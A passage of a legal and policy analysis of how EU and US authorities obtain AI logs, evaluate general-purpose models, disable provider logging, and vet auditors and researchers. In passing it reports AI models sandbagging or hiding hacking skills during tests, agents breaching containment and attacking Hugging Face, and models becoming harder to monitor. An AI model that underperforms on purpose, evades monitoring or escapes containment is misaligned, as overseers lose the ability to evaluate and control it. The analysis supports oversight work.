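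Article 21 binds only providers. To get logs from a deployer, an authority can rely on the deployer's general duty to cooperate under Article 26 and on the Market Surveillance Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2019/1020), the EU's general law on checking products after sale. That regulation lets authorities demand relevant documents and data in any format and make unannounced inspections. Article 74 of the AI Act extends those powers to everyone the Act covers, including deployers, and lets authorities carry out some inspections remotely.

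Article 74 also gives authorities full access to a provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test a high-risk system. They can see source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other methods have failed or proved insufficient. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, criticise the Act for applying many of these powers only "where relevant" or "as appropriate" without giving examples. They also expect it to be hard to work out which authority supervises which system, because the Act divides the work among product regulators, financial supervisors and data protection authorities.

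Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have their own right to information under Article 77. The original Act let them request documentation from companies and required them to tell the market surveillance authority when they did. Under the Omnibus, their requests go through that authority, which must respond without undue delay and get the material from the company if necessary. The new text covers "information or documentation" rather than only documentation, which makes it easier to argue that logs are included. The bodies keep any power that other laws give them to question companies directly.

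### A recruitment agent and its two regulators

Suppose a Belgian supermarket chain needs to fill 20 warehouse jobs. It uses an AI recruitment agent that a Belgian software company developed and runs on its own cloud. The agent reads and scores 600 applications and proposes a shortlist of 60. After a recruiter approves the shortlist, the agent e-mails rejections to the other 540 applicants. One of them, Samira, had taken two years off work to look after a child. She suspects that the agent marks applicants down for career breaks, so she complains to the equality body.

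| Record | Who holds it | Duty to keep it under the Act | How an authority can get it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's run: applications read, scores, tool calls | Software company | At least six months, Article 19 | Reasoned request to the software company, Article 21 |
| Scores and alerts copied automatically to the employer | Supermarket chain | At least six months, Article 26 | Demand to the chain under the Market Surveillance Regulation |
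| The recruiter's notes, typed into separate staff software | Supermarket chain | Probably none, because the agent did not generate them | The same demand, if the chain still has them |
| Delivery records for the rejections | E-mail company | None | Probably not under the Act, unless the e-mail company is also a provider or deployer |

If the software company built its agent on another company's model, one national authority can deal with both the software company and the supermarket chain. The equality body asks that authority for the logs, and the authority asks the companies. The equality body will need many applicants' scores, because Samira's alone cannot show whether the agent treated applicants with career breaks differently. Samira has separate rights to her own data and to an explanation, but these articles do not let her read the logs.

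If the software company also developed the general-purpose model inside the agent, the Omnibus gives the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, exclusive responsibility for supervising the system and its provider. The same applies if two companies in one group developed the model and the system. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, regulated products and some systems provided by police forces and banks. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

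The supermarket chain, however, stays under the Belgian authority, because the AI Office supervises a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the same group. The AI Office could therefore demand the agent's scores while the Belgian authority demanded the recruiter's notes. An investigator would need both to tell whether the recruiter had checked the agent's work or just accepted it. The Omnibus requires the authorities to cooperate, but they would still have to agree on what to request. The equality body would presumably have to ask the AI Office for the software company's records, since the Office acts as the market surveillance authority for that company.

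The logs could also be deleted before the AI Office acts. If the Belgian authority suspects the software company, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request to investigate. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. The software company might lawfully delete the logs after six months, and some of those months will already have passed before anyone complains. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, so the Belgian authority should ask for such an order in its first letter. Article 74 does not explicitly give national authorities a similar power.

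The AI Office also has powers similar to those that critics wanted for the OpenAI investigation. Its officials can enter business premises, copy data, seal records, question staff, and appoint outside experts and auditors to help. If a company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must assist, with the police if necessary.

### Nobody has to log the regulators' reading

None of these articles requires an authority to record which logs its staff opened or what they searched for. Article 78 instead allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" and requires them to secure it against intrusion and delete it once they no longer need it. Staff need security clearance to read the technical documentation of certain systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities provide, but the Act does not require it for reading a supermarket's job applications. Under the Omnibus,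 the AI Office may use what it collects under its new powers only for the purposes of the Act.

These rules would forbid an official from looking up a neighbour among the 600 applicants, but would not help anyone detect it. National law on official secrecy and data protection would govern any punishment. Deleting the applications afterwards protects the applicants, but without a query log it also removes much of the evidence of what the official read.

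The omission is odd, because EU law requires such records elsewhere. The Omnibus lets companies use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect bias in their systems, but only if they document who had access to the data. The EU's directive on police data goes further and requires police systems to log when and why someone consulted personal data and, as far as possible, who did so. A similar rule for market surveillance would need only a short amendment.

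Some authorities may still record their own reading of the logs as a normal security measure. Each would decide for itself what to record and who reviews the record. A company under investigation by the AI Office would probably not see this record, because its right to inspect the Office's file excludes internal documents.

### No common log format yet

An authority that supervises twenty recruitment agents could compare them much more easily if their logs had the same structure. Two standards in preparation might help. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes common logging capabilities and an information model for the records. The European draft prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to Article 12.

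*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. DIN, the German standards institute, now lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and its European version as a final draft. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies, said in October 2025 that they aimed to have the standards for the Act available by the end of 2026. The iTeh Standards catalogue now lists planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970.

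That would leave about six months before the recruitment rules apply. After publication, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Only after citation can a company that follows the standard be legally presumed to comply. Companies that wait for citation before designing their logging risk missing the deadline.

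The standards will probably not make logs uniform. The May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1 has sections on choosing events to log, on storage and retention, and on protecting logs, but its table of contents has no heading for giving regulators access. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, explains that under the draft, companies should identify the appropriate events through risk management. Two providers could follow the draft carefully and still disagree on whether to record a career break as a factor in a score. A shared information model would help an authority read both logs, but any event that one provider had decided not to record would still be missing.

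### What a provider can do about an excessive request

Suppose the Belgian authority investigates Samira's complaint and demands two years of logs covering all the software company's customers. The company can ask for the reasons, since Article 21 requires a reasoned request. If the authority issues a binding order, Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation requires it to state the exact grounds and tell the company how to challenge the order. Unless the matter is urgent, the authority must also give the company at least ten working days to present its case before issuing the order.

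The company's best argument would be that the authority does not need so much data. The Market Surveillance Regulation requires proportionality, and the "strictly necessary" test in Article 78 of the AI Act is stricter still. The company could offer the logs for the warehouse jobs with names replaced by codes, and add other customers' logs only if the scores looked suspicious. If the authority refused, the company could go to a national court. The applicants have no part in this exchange, so they depend on the company to object for them, and it may care more about its scoring method than about their privacy.

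The AI Office can make a simple request or a request by decision. A company may decline a simple request, but it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. A request by decision is binding, and the company can challenge it before the EU's Court of Justice, but the challenge does not automatically suspend it. Except for smaller companies, the maximum fine for defying the decision is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. If an inspection requires a national judge's approval, the judge checks that the coercive measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's case file.

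A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that companies still have the advantage, because regulators must meet a demanding and undefined test of strict necessity, while a company can often obstruct access just by claiming a trade secret. The point about necessity is convincing, because a company can dispute each request while the six months for which it must keep the logs run out. The point about trade secrets is more a prediction about practice than a description of the law. Article 21 requires authorities to treat logs as confidential once they receive them, and it has no exception that lets a provider withhold logs because they contain trade secrets.

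Industry has objected mainly to giving authorities access to source code and training data. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou cite a report that Microsoft, Google and other large technology companies raised concerns about trade secrets while the EU was drafting the Act. Other critics warned that the data sets might no longer exist when an authority asked for them, and that forcing companies to keep them could conflict with data protection law, which generally requires them to hold as little personal data as possible.

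The privacy objection is at least as strong for logs as for source code, since a recruitment agent's logs consist largely of other people's job applications. The trade-secret objection is probably weaker for logs, though a detailed transcript can reveal the agent's instructions and how it weighs applicants. Both objections are reasons for an authority to narrow its request or to read the logs on the provider's own systems. Article 21 seems to allow reading them there, because it requires "access" and does not mention copies. But the provider could then record the authority's searches, and the Act does not prohibit this.

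## The European Commission's power to examine models without being logged

A company that lets officials read logs on its own systems can usually record what they searched for. Since August 2026, however, when the European Commission examines a general-purpose AI model, it has been able to order the provider to switch off any logging that would show what the examiners did. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks, and companies build them into many products, including agents.

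The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for these models on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

### From a letter to an evaluation

The Commission normally starts by sending the provider a letter. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets it request the documents that the Act already requires the provider to write, or "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. The letter must state its legal basis and purpose, the information requested, the deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

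*Article 92* also lets the AI Office test the model itself if the answers under Article 91 are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office is investigating systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm such as a model escaping human control. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. It can demand access through an API, which other software uses to send prompts to the model, or by other technical means, including source code. As with a request under Article 91, it must tell the provider why.

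Under Article 101, the maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion, as Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A provider can be fined for refusing access for an evaluation even if its model complies with every other rule.

### Access at the level of an employee

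The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, explains what "further appropriate technical means" of access are, which the AI Act leaves undefined. The Commission can demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers set during training), access to the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using the model. Its access can match that of any of the provider's employees, and the regulation does not limit it to that.

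The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the provider's systems. This matters because a low processing limit held METR's investigators back on their first visit to OpenAI.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) supports such deep access on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. An examiner who can only send prompts may not notice that a model is underperforming on purpose. Uuk cites METR, which described its own 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model as "not robust to sandbagging", the usual term for such underperformance.

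AI & Partners, a Dutch business association quoted by PPC Land, objected that the standard would be inconsistent because employees' access differs between providers. It preferred "access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". The inconsistency is probably small, because every provider must have some employees who can access the weights. The final regulation requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

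Article 2(3) contains the power over logging. It lets the Commission order a provider to switch off "any logging measures" capable of recording its access to the model, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. The Commission consulted on a draft in March and April 2026 and then changed several provisions that critics had attacked:

| | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
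| --- | --- | --- |
| Logging of the Commission's access | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to "disable" it |
| Experts' interests | No duty to declare them | Every expert must declare them |
| Provider's objections to an expert | No formal route | Provider may submit "reasoned observations" |
| Look-back at experts' contracts | 12 months | At least 12 months |
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | 21 days |

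Without the word "remove", the provision is harder to read as an order to uninstall logging software or delete old logs. Otherwise the Commission kept the power as it was.

How much a provider would have to switch off depends on what "necessary" means. Suppose the AI Office suspects that a model hides its hacking skills when it recognises a test. Two outside experts spend three weeks on the question and send the model 20,000 prompts. The provider's systems might record their work in four ways:

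| Record | What it could reveal to the provider | What the provider loses without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts and answers | What the experts suspect | The means to repeat the test |
| Sign-ins | Who is working, and when | Evidence that a thief used an expert's account |
| Amount of text processed | The size and timing of the tests | A warning of unusually heavy use |
| Commands on the host servers | Which parts of the model the experts inspected or changed | Evidence that someone copied the weights |

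There is a strong case for disabling logs of the Commission's prompts. The case for disabling sign-in logs is weak, because the provider already knows that an evaluation is under way. The regulation covers "any" logging measures, though on a narrow reading the Commission could hide its prompts and leave the security logs running. The regulation does not require the Commission to consult the provider's security staff before deciding what to switch off.

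### Whether this reaches agents' logs

Article 2(3) concerns records of the Commission's own access to a model. It does not allow the Commission to require a provider to stop logging what its agents do for customers or to delete the transcripts it already holds.

The Commission can probably get those transcripts as "additional information" under Article 91 if it needs them to assess compliance. The provider would then search its own records and send what it found. When OpenAI did much the same for METR, its first selection missed most of the relevant activity.

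It is less certain that the Commission could search the logs itself during an evaluation. Some employees of an AI company can presumably search its transcripts, so access at their level might include the search tool. But the regulation grants access to "the general-purpose AI model" and its elements, and a provider could argue that a database of past runs is not an element of the model. The AI Office seems not to have settled a related question, which is whether evaluators who work inside AI companies for long periods should see logs. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announces a January 2027 workshop on these evaluators and lists "internal deployment logs" among the things they might see.

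If the Commission did get into the log database, a literal reading of Article 2(3) would let the provider record the Commission's searches, because searching a database is not access to a model. But if the examiners used the provider's model to read the logs, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI, their instructions would be prompts, and the Commission could have the logging of those prompts switched off. The secrecy of an investigation could therefore depend on which search tool the examiners chose, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

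### The case for working unseen

Uuk calls the power over logging proportionate, because a provider that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them. In the example, a provider that saw the first thousand prompts could train the model to answer the next thousand differently. It could also recognise the experts' account and send their prompts to a better-behaved version. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

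Even an honest provider could learn too much from the AI Office's prompts. If a whistleblower had told the office about a specific failure, a few precise prompts could let managers guess which employee had reported it. This is a practical risk because the office runs a confidential reporting tool for such employees.

Investigators also don't normally share their working notes with the company they are investigating. The Commission's competition inspectors arrive unannounced for the same reason. A model evaluation is unusual because it runs on the company's own equipment, which would automatically record the investigators' work unless logging were turned off.

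### What goes missing without a record

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, objected more on grounds of security than fairness. It argued that disabling logs conflicts with Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect them against attack. It added that providers may need the same logs to satisfy data protection authorities, cybersecurity agencies or financial regulators. CCIA Europe proposed keeping the logging on and protecting the Commission with confidentiality commitments and controlled testing environments.

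The security concern is valid because the regulation lets the Commission reduce a provider's ability to detect theft while giving outsiders access to the weights, which may be the provider's most valuable asset. The theft of METR's access key shows that attackers could realistically gain access through evaluators' credentials. A thief who used an expert's credentials during an unlogged evaluation would leave few traces in the provider's systems.

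CCIA Europe's proposed solution is less convincing because, if the provider runs the controlled environment, the Commission has only the provider's promise that nobody will look at the logs. The provider has a reason to look, since it could be fined 3% of its turnover if the tests go badly.

Without a record, it is also harder to catch an official or expert who misuses access. The servers that host a model may hold customers' conversations, and an expert might look up an acquaintance or pass a trade secret to a competitor. The provider might suspect this but would have little evidence to show a court or the Commission.

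The provider would also struggle to contest the findings. Suppose that in 40 of the experts' tests the model showed hacking skills that the provider had never reported. The provider will want to know whether that was 40 out of 50 attempts or 40 out of 20,000, what the failed prompts looked like, and whether the experts had changed the system's state beforehand. Without its own logs, it has to rely on whatever records the Commission kept and is willing to show.

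These objections are reasons to keep a record, but not necessarily for the provider to keep it. Although the regulation doesn't require it to, the Commission could log its own examiners' work and let a third party inspect the log, or store a sealed record of queries that neither it nor the provider could open alone.

### What the Commission must keep and who could ask for it

None of the regulation's fifteen articles requires the Commission to record its examiners' prompts, commands or searches. Some records will still exist, because the decision demanding access sets out the means and conditions of that access, and the Commission has to prove any infringement it alleges. But if an examination produced 20,000 transcripts and 40 supported the Commission's case, it would have a strong reason to save those 40 and less reason to save the rest.

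A provider can ask to see the Commission's file only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings. It then receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers and technical experts named by the provider can normally read the whole file without redactions, under conditions that the Commission sets. But the European Commission's regulation excludes the Commission's internal documents from this access, and it is unclear from the text whether the failed tests in the example would count as internal. The provider has at least 21 days to reply to the findings, in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence.

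Three EU bodies outside the Commission might investigate further, but the regulation does not give any of them a role in checking how examiners used their access.

The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces data protection law against EU institutions. It can demand information from the Commission and enter its premises, and in 2024 it ruled that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke that law. It would be the right body to approach if an examiner had read customers' conversations without good reason. But its powers cover only personal data, so a stolen trade secret or a badly designed test would normally fall outside them. It can fine an institution at most €50,000 per infringement.

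The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration and can inspect the Commission's documents, including confidential ones. Failing to keep a proper record of an evaluation could well count as maladministration. The Ombudsman's recommendations do not bind the Commission, though they can embarrass it.

The Court of Justice has the strongest powers. A provider can ask it to annul a decision demanding access, and can argue that Article 2(3) goes beyond what the AI Act authorised, since Article 92 does not mention logging. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court can cancel, reduce or increase it, and can order the Commission to produce documents. However, AI & Partners complained that a provider cannot contest the terms of access before it must comply. Bringing a case does not automatically suspend the decision, so the unlogged evaluation would probably be over before the Court ruled.

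None of these bodies can inspect a record that the Commission never made. A dispute over text messages between Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and the head of Pfizer illustrates the problem of missing records. The Ombudsman found maladministration in 2022. In 2025 the General Court, the lower of the two courts that make up the Court of Justice, ruled that the Commission had not plausibly explained why it did not have the messages. The court annulled the Commission's refusal to release them, but the ruling did not lead to their recovery.

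### Vetting the outside experts

The European Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list drawn from such a call, through public procurement, or directly from the AI Act's scientific panel. The panel's 60 specialists advise the AI Office and warn it of systemic risks. The Commission publishes their biographies and declarations of interest.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission. It has to assess whether the expert has access to security protocols, though CCIA Europe had wanted such access to be a strict condition of appointment. Each expert must declare interests and promise to keep secrets and maintain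 security protocols.

The rules require the Commission to weigh these ties, but they do not automatically exclude anyone. METR's case shows how hard that could be. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired METR, among other specialists, to help its regulators recognise models that might evade human oversight. METR has since made agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Hjalmar Wijk, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, also sits on the scientific panel in a personal capacity. If the Commission appointed Wijk to evaluate an OpenAI model, it would have an evaluator who knows the company's records better than almost any other outsider, but both OpenAI and its critics could find grounds to object.

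Uuk compared the draft with the rules of other EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority makes experts declare five years of interests. Uuk would set less strict rules for AI until August 2028. Experts could come straight from AI companies, because so few others know how to evaluate the models, but they could not return to the industry for a year afterwards.

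The final regulation has no such bar on returning, and it is stricter with the provider's advisers than with the Commission's experts. If an outside lawyer or expert who read the Commission's file for the provider goes to work for that provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation, both the adviser and the provider must tell the Commission. The regulation places no equivalent duty on an expert who examined the weights for the Commission, although the general duty of professional secrecy in the EU treaties continues after the work ends.

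A provider that distrusts an expert can send the Commission its reasons. The Commission may then end the appointment if those reasons "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. This is hard for a company to prove when it cannot see how the expert is using the access. The Commission may also dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt or who fails to protect confidential information. Dismissal is the only penalty in the regulation for an expert who misuses access. A provider that suffered a loss could sue the EU for damages, but it would have to prove what the expert did.

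### First use of the powers

The AI Office sent its first formal letters on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the letters went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name the companies. Its spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*. Such letters come before any formal investigation.

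The questions became more specific after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about models escaping control, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves. Panel members then contributed questions to new requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Office also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

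To list every breach, a company has to search its own logs and decide what counts as a breach. The Commission can fine it for an incomplete answer, but can discover the gap only from the logs or another source, such as a victim or a whistleblower. Three civil society groups made a similar point in an open letter in November, which Uuk summarises. They said that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The Commission does not appear to have ordered an evaluation under Article 92 yet, so nobody outside it knows how it would use the power over logging.

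The AI Act may not cover all of the incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape from a test environment. The research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face was never on the market, so OpenAI could argue that it had no obligations to the Commission for that model. The argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack and was already available to the public.

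The AI Office also has limited staff for this work. Christoph described the unit for models with systemic risk as small and cited a recommendation to raise the number of staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. At the end of July, the Commission announced 38 more staff for the Office (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). With over 30 companies to question, the Office will probably rely heavily on outside experts for any evaluation, which makes the gaps in the supervision of those experts more important.

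### A British regulator questions developers

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, announced on 8 October 2026 that it had contacted several developers after reports of AI agents getting round safeguards (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). It also asked for evidence by 20 November on how agents handle personal data. On the same day as the announcement, it reported that ten large AI developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to, and said it would check that they kept their promises.

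The British government tests AI models itself, through its AI Security Institute. Data protection law applies to the institute as it does to a company, and the ICO can demand information from both. If the institute's testers came across people's conversations while examining a model, the ICO could ask what they had read, why they needed it and what record they had kept. The European Data Protection Supervisor can question the Commission in much the same way.

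Like the Supervisor, the ICO can pursue only matters involving personal data. It could investigate a tester who read a stranger's medical questions, but would have little authority over one who copied a model's weights.

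## How outside auditors are accredited

Six American AI companies have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but no federal law defines who qualifies as one, so a company could meet its pledge by hiring anyone it chose to call an auditor. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed a White House accord in September that promised independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The deadline followed a meeting with the administration's AI task force. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

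Accreditation is meant to prevent that. The European Union already vets academic researchers before they read online platforms' private records, but the American schemes for AI auditors exist only as bills and drafts.

### One application under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives approved researchers access to non-public data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers have been able to apply since the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, according to *Technical conditions and procedures under which providers of very large online platforms* by Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission.

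Suppose Elena, who studies online fraud at a university in Sofia, suspects that criminals use AI agents to run fake shops on Instagram. She wants to know when each shop that Instagram removed opened, what warning signs the company's systems recorded, and how long the company took to act.

Elena applies through a portal that the Commission runs for researchers, companies and national authorities, described in CADE's *European Commission adopted Delegated Regulation on data access under Digital Services Act*. Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, an authority that enforces the Act. The Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides on her application because Instagram's owner, Meta, has its European headquarters in Dublin. She may instead apply through the Bulgarian coordinator, which would make a first assessment and send it to the Irish one.

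Article 40 sets seven tests:

| Test | What Elena has to show |
| --- | --- |
| Affiliation | She belongs to a research organisation, such as a university |
| Independence | She is independent of commercial interests |
| Funding | She discloses who pays for the research |
| Security | She can keep this particular data safe and confidential, and explains how |
| Necessity | She needs these records, for these dates |
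| Purpose | The research helps people understand systemic risks in the EU, or judge what platforms do about them |
| Publication | She will publish the results free of charge |

The independence test is the hardest to apply because Article 40 does not define independence. *The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data* (2025), a summary by the Polish regulator UKE, describes independence as having no commercial ties. A strict reading could exclude Elena if her department had ever taken a grant from Meta. Under a looser reading, she would be excluded only if a company stood to gain from this project.

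Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* states that necessity also requires the data to be limited in scope. Elena would probably get the records of removed shops but would struggle to justify requesting their customers' private messages.

The Irish coordinator has up to 80 working days to decide. If it approves, it gives Elena the status of "vetted researcher" for this project only and sends Meta a reasoned request for the data. She would have to apply again to study TikTok or to ask Meta a different question. Unlike a professional licence, the approval determines both who gets access and what they may read.

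Meta then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that handing it over would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose another way of giving access, and the coordinator has 15 days to rule. If Meta still objects, it can ask for mediation or go to court. Article 40 gives Elena no equivalent procedure if the coordinator rejects her application, so she would have to rely on whatever appeal Irish law allows.

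### How the researcher reads the data

The coordinator also decides how Elena gets the data. Meta might send her files, let her software query a database, or give her access to a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where she can analyse records but not take them away.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) requires whoever operates a secure environment to give each researcher a separate user identity, restrict them to the approved data, and keep access logs long enough to audit what they did. The Commission's rules for examining AI models have no such requirement.

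The protection has gaps. If Meta sends Elena files, her university's systems may be the only ones that record which rows she opened. If Meta operates the environment, it can watch her searches, though she has already described the research in her application.

The coordinator can withdraw Elena's access if it finds that she no longer meets the tests. It can investigate on its own initiative or after a tip, including one from Meta, but must let her respond before it withdraws access. The Digital Services Act sets no fine for researchers who misuse data. If Elena looked up an acquaintance, any punishment would have to come from her university or under data protection law.

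### Delays and disputes

Even an application filed on the scheme's first day could have taken until late February 2026 to reach a platform. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025), written by researchers in the scheme's first months, reported that significant legal, technical and organisational barriers still hindered their work. Coimisiún na Meán surveyed 116 researchers about their needs and readiness in spring 2025, so there was interest before the scheme opened.

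In December 2025 the Commission imposed its largest penalty so far, fining X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to publicly visible data on the platform. A company that resists sharing public data is unlikely to share its internal records willingly.

Trade politics can also affect the scheme. Seiling, Ohme and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Time To Deliver* that the Commission published the detailed rules shortly before a deadline in its trade negotiations with the United States, where many of the platforms are based.

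For AI agents, the narrow scope is a bigger limitation. The affiliation test excludes commercial auditors, and an AI company is covered only if it runs a platform or search engine of the required size. Ana's travel company, for example, would not be covered.

### Four American proposals

On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups urged the US Senate to require independent audits of AI models. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Anthropic had written a fourth, but none of the four is law.

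| Proposal | Stage | Who examines the company | Power to stop a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, 2 December 2026 | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block its release |
| MONITOR Act | Announced 3 December 2026 | Independent verification organisations | Developer needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July 2026, since revised | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
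| Anthropic's draft | Leaked 16 October 2026 | Evaluators who certify themselves | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |

The SAFE AI Act would avoid the need to accredit private firms. Its evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally. An evaluator based at OpenAI might have noticed the agents' message board before Hugging Face's security team traced the attack. But the right to test a model is different from the right to read the logs of agents already running, and an evaluator would need both to investigate such an incident.

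Government evaluators would also face clear penalties for leaks. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who unlawfully discloses a company's confidential information can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. A private auditor who does the same would mainly risk a lawsuit from the company.

Public employment does not guarantee independence, though. The Commerce Department already has a centre that tests AI models. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An evaluator whose superiors answer to the president may find it hard to criticise a company he favours or clear one he dislikes.

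Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would leave auditing to private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that they would need no licence and that the department could never set standards for them. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A court would decide, "without deference" to the evaluator or the department, whether to block the model, so the finding might have little influence. After the draft was criticised, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise its wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of its other problems.

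### Getting and losing a licence under the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most detailed American plan for licensing AI auditors. It describes two examinations.

The first is a yearly compliance audit. It applies to companies that develop the most heavily trained models and that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own published safety framework. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with specialists in the safety of such models. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, though the company may pay for the audit.

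The second examination applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. In it, a licensed organisation judges whether the company's framework, governance and monitoring are good enough. A compliance auditor reading the logs might confirm that OpenAI's monitors ran as its framework required, while a licensed organisation would have to ask why they missed 1,200 agents talking to one another.

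A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, with each weighted by likelihood and size. Few auditors in any field have to make such a judgement. A financial auditor checks whether a company's accounts are accurate, and investors decide whether the company is worth owning.

To get a licence, an organisation would have to show an Under Secretary of Commerce that it is independent of the AI industry. It would also have to report its funding sources and submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors, how it would follow up on problems, and how it would update its methods as the technology changes. Expert panels could advise on whether to grant the licence.

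The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if its plan was misleading, if it lost its independence, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. The organisation would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company then failed to carry out.

This last rule gives auditors a strong reason to search thoroughly, since a missed danger could close their business, but also a reason to report every conceivable problem, because a warning on file is their best defence. A regulator could then receive reports with one serious finding among two hundred cautious ones.

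The licensing rules would have to provide a secure way to submit reports and protect trade secrets. The July text does not require those rules to cover recording which files an auditor opened. It also does not list misuse of a company's records as a separate reason to revoke a licence, although a licence could be revoked for breaking any duty the bill places on licensed organisations. The Under Secretary could add a logging rule under a general power to make any other rules the scheme needs.

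### What a certificate would establish

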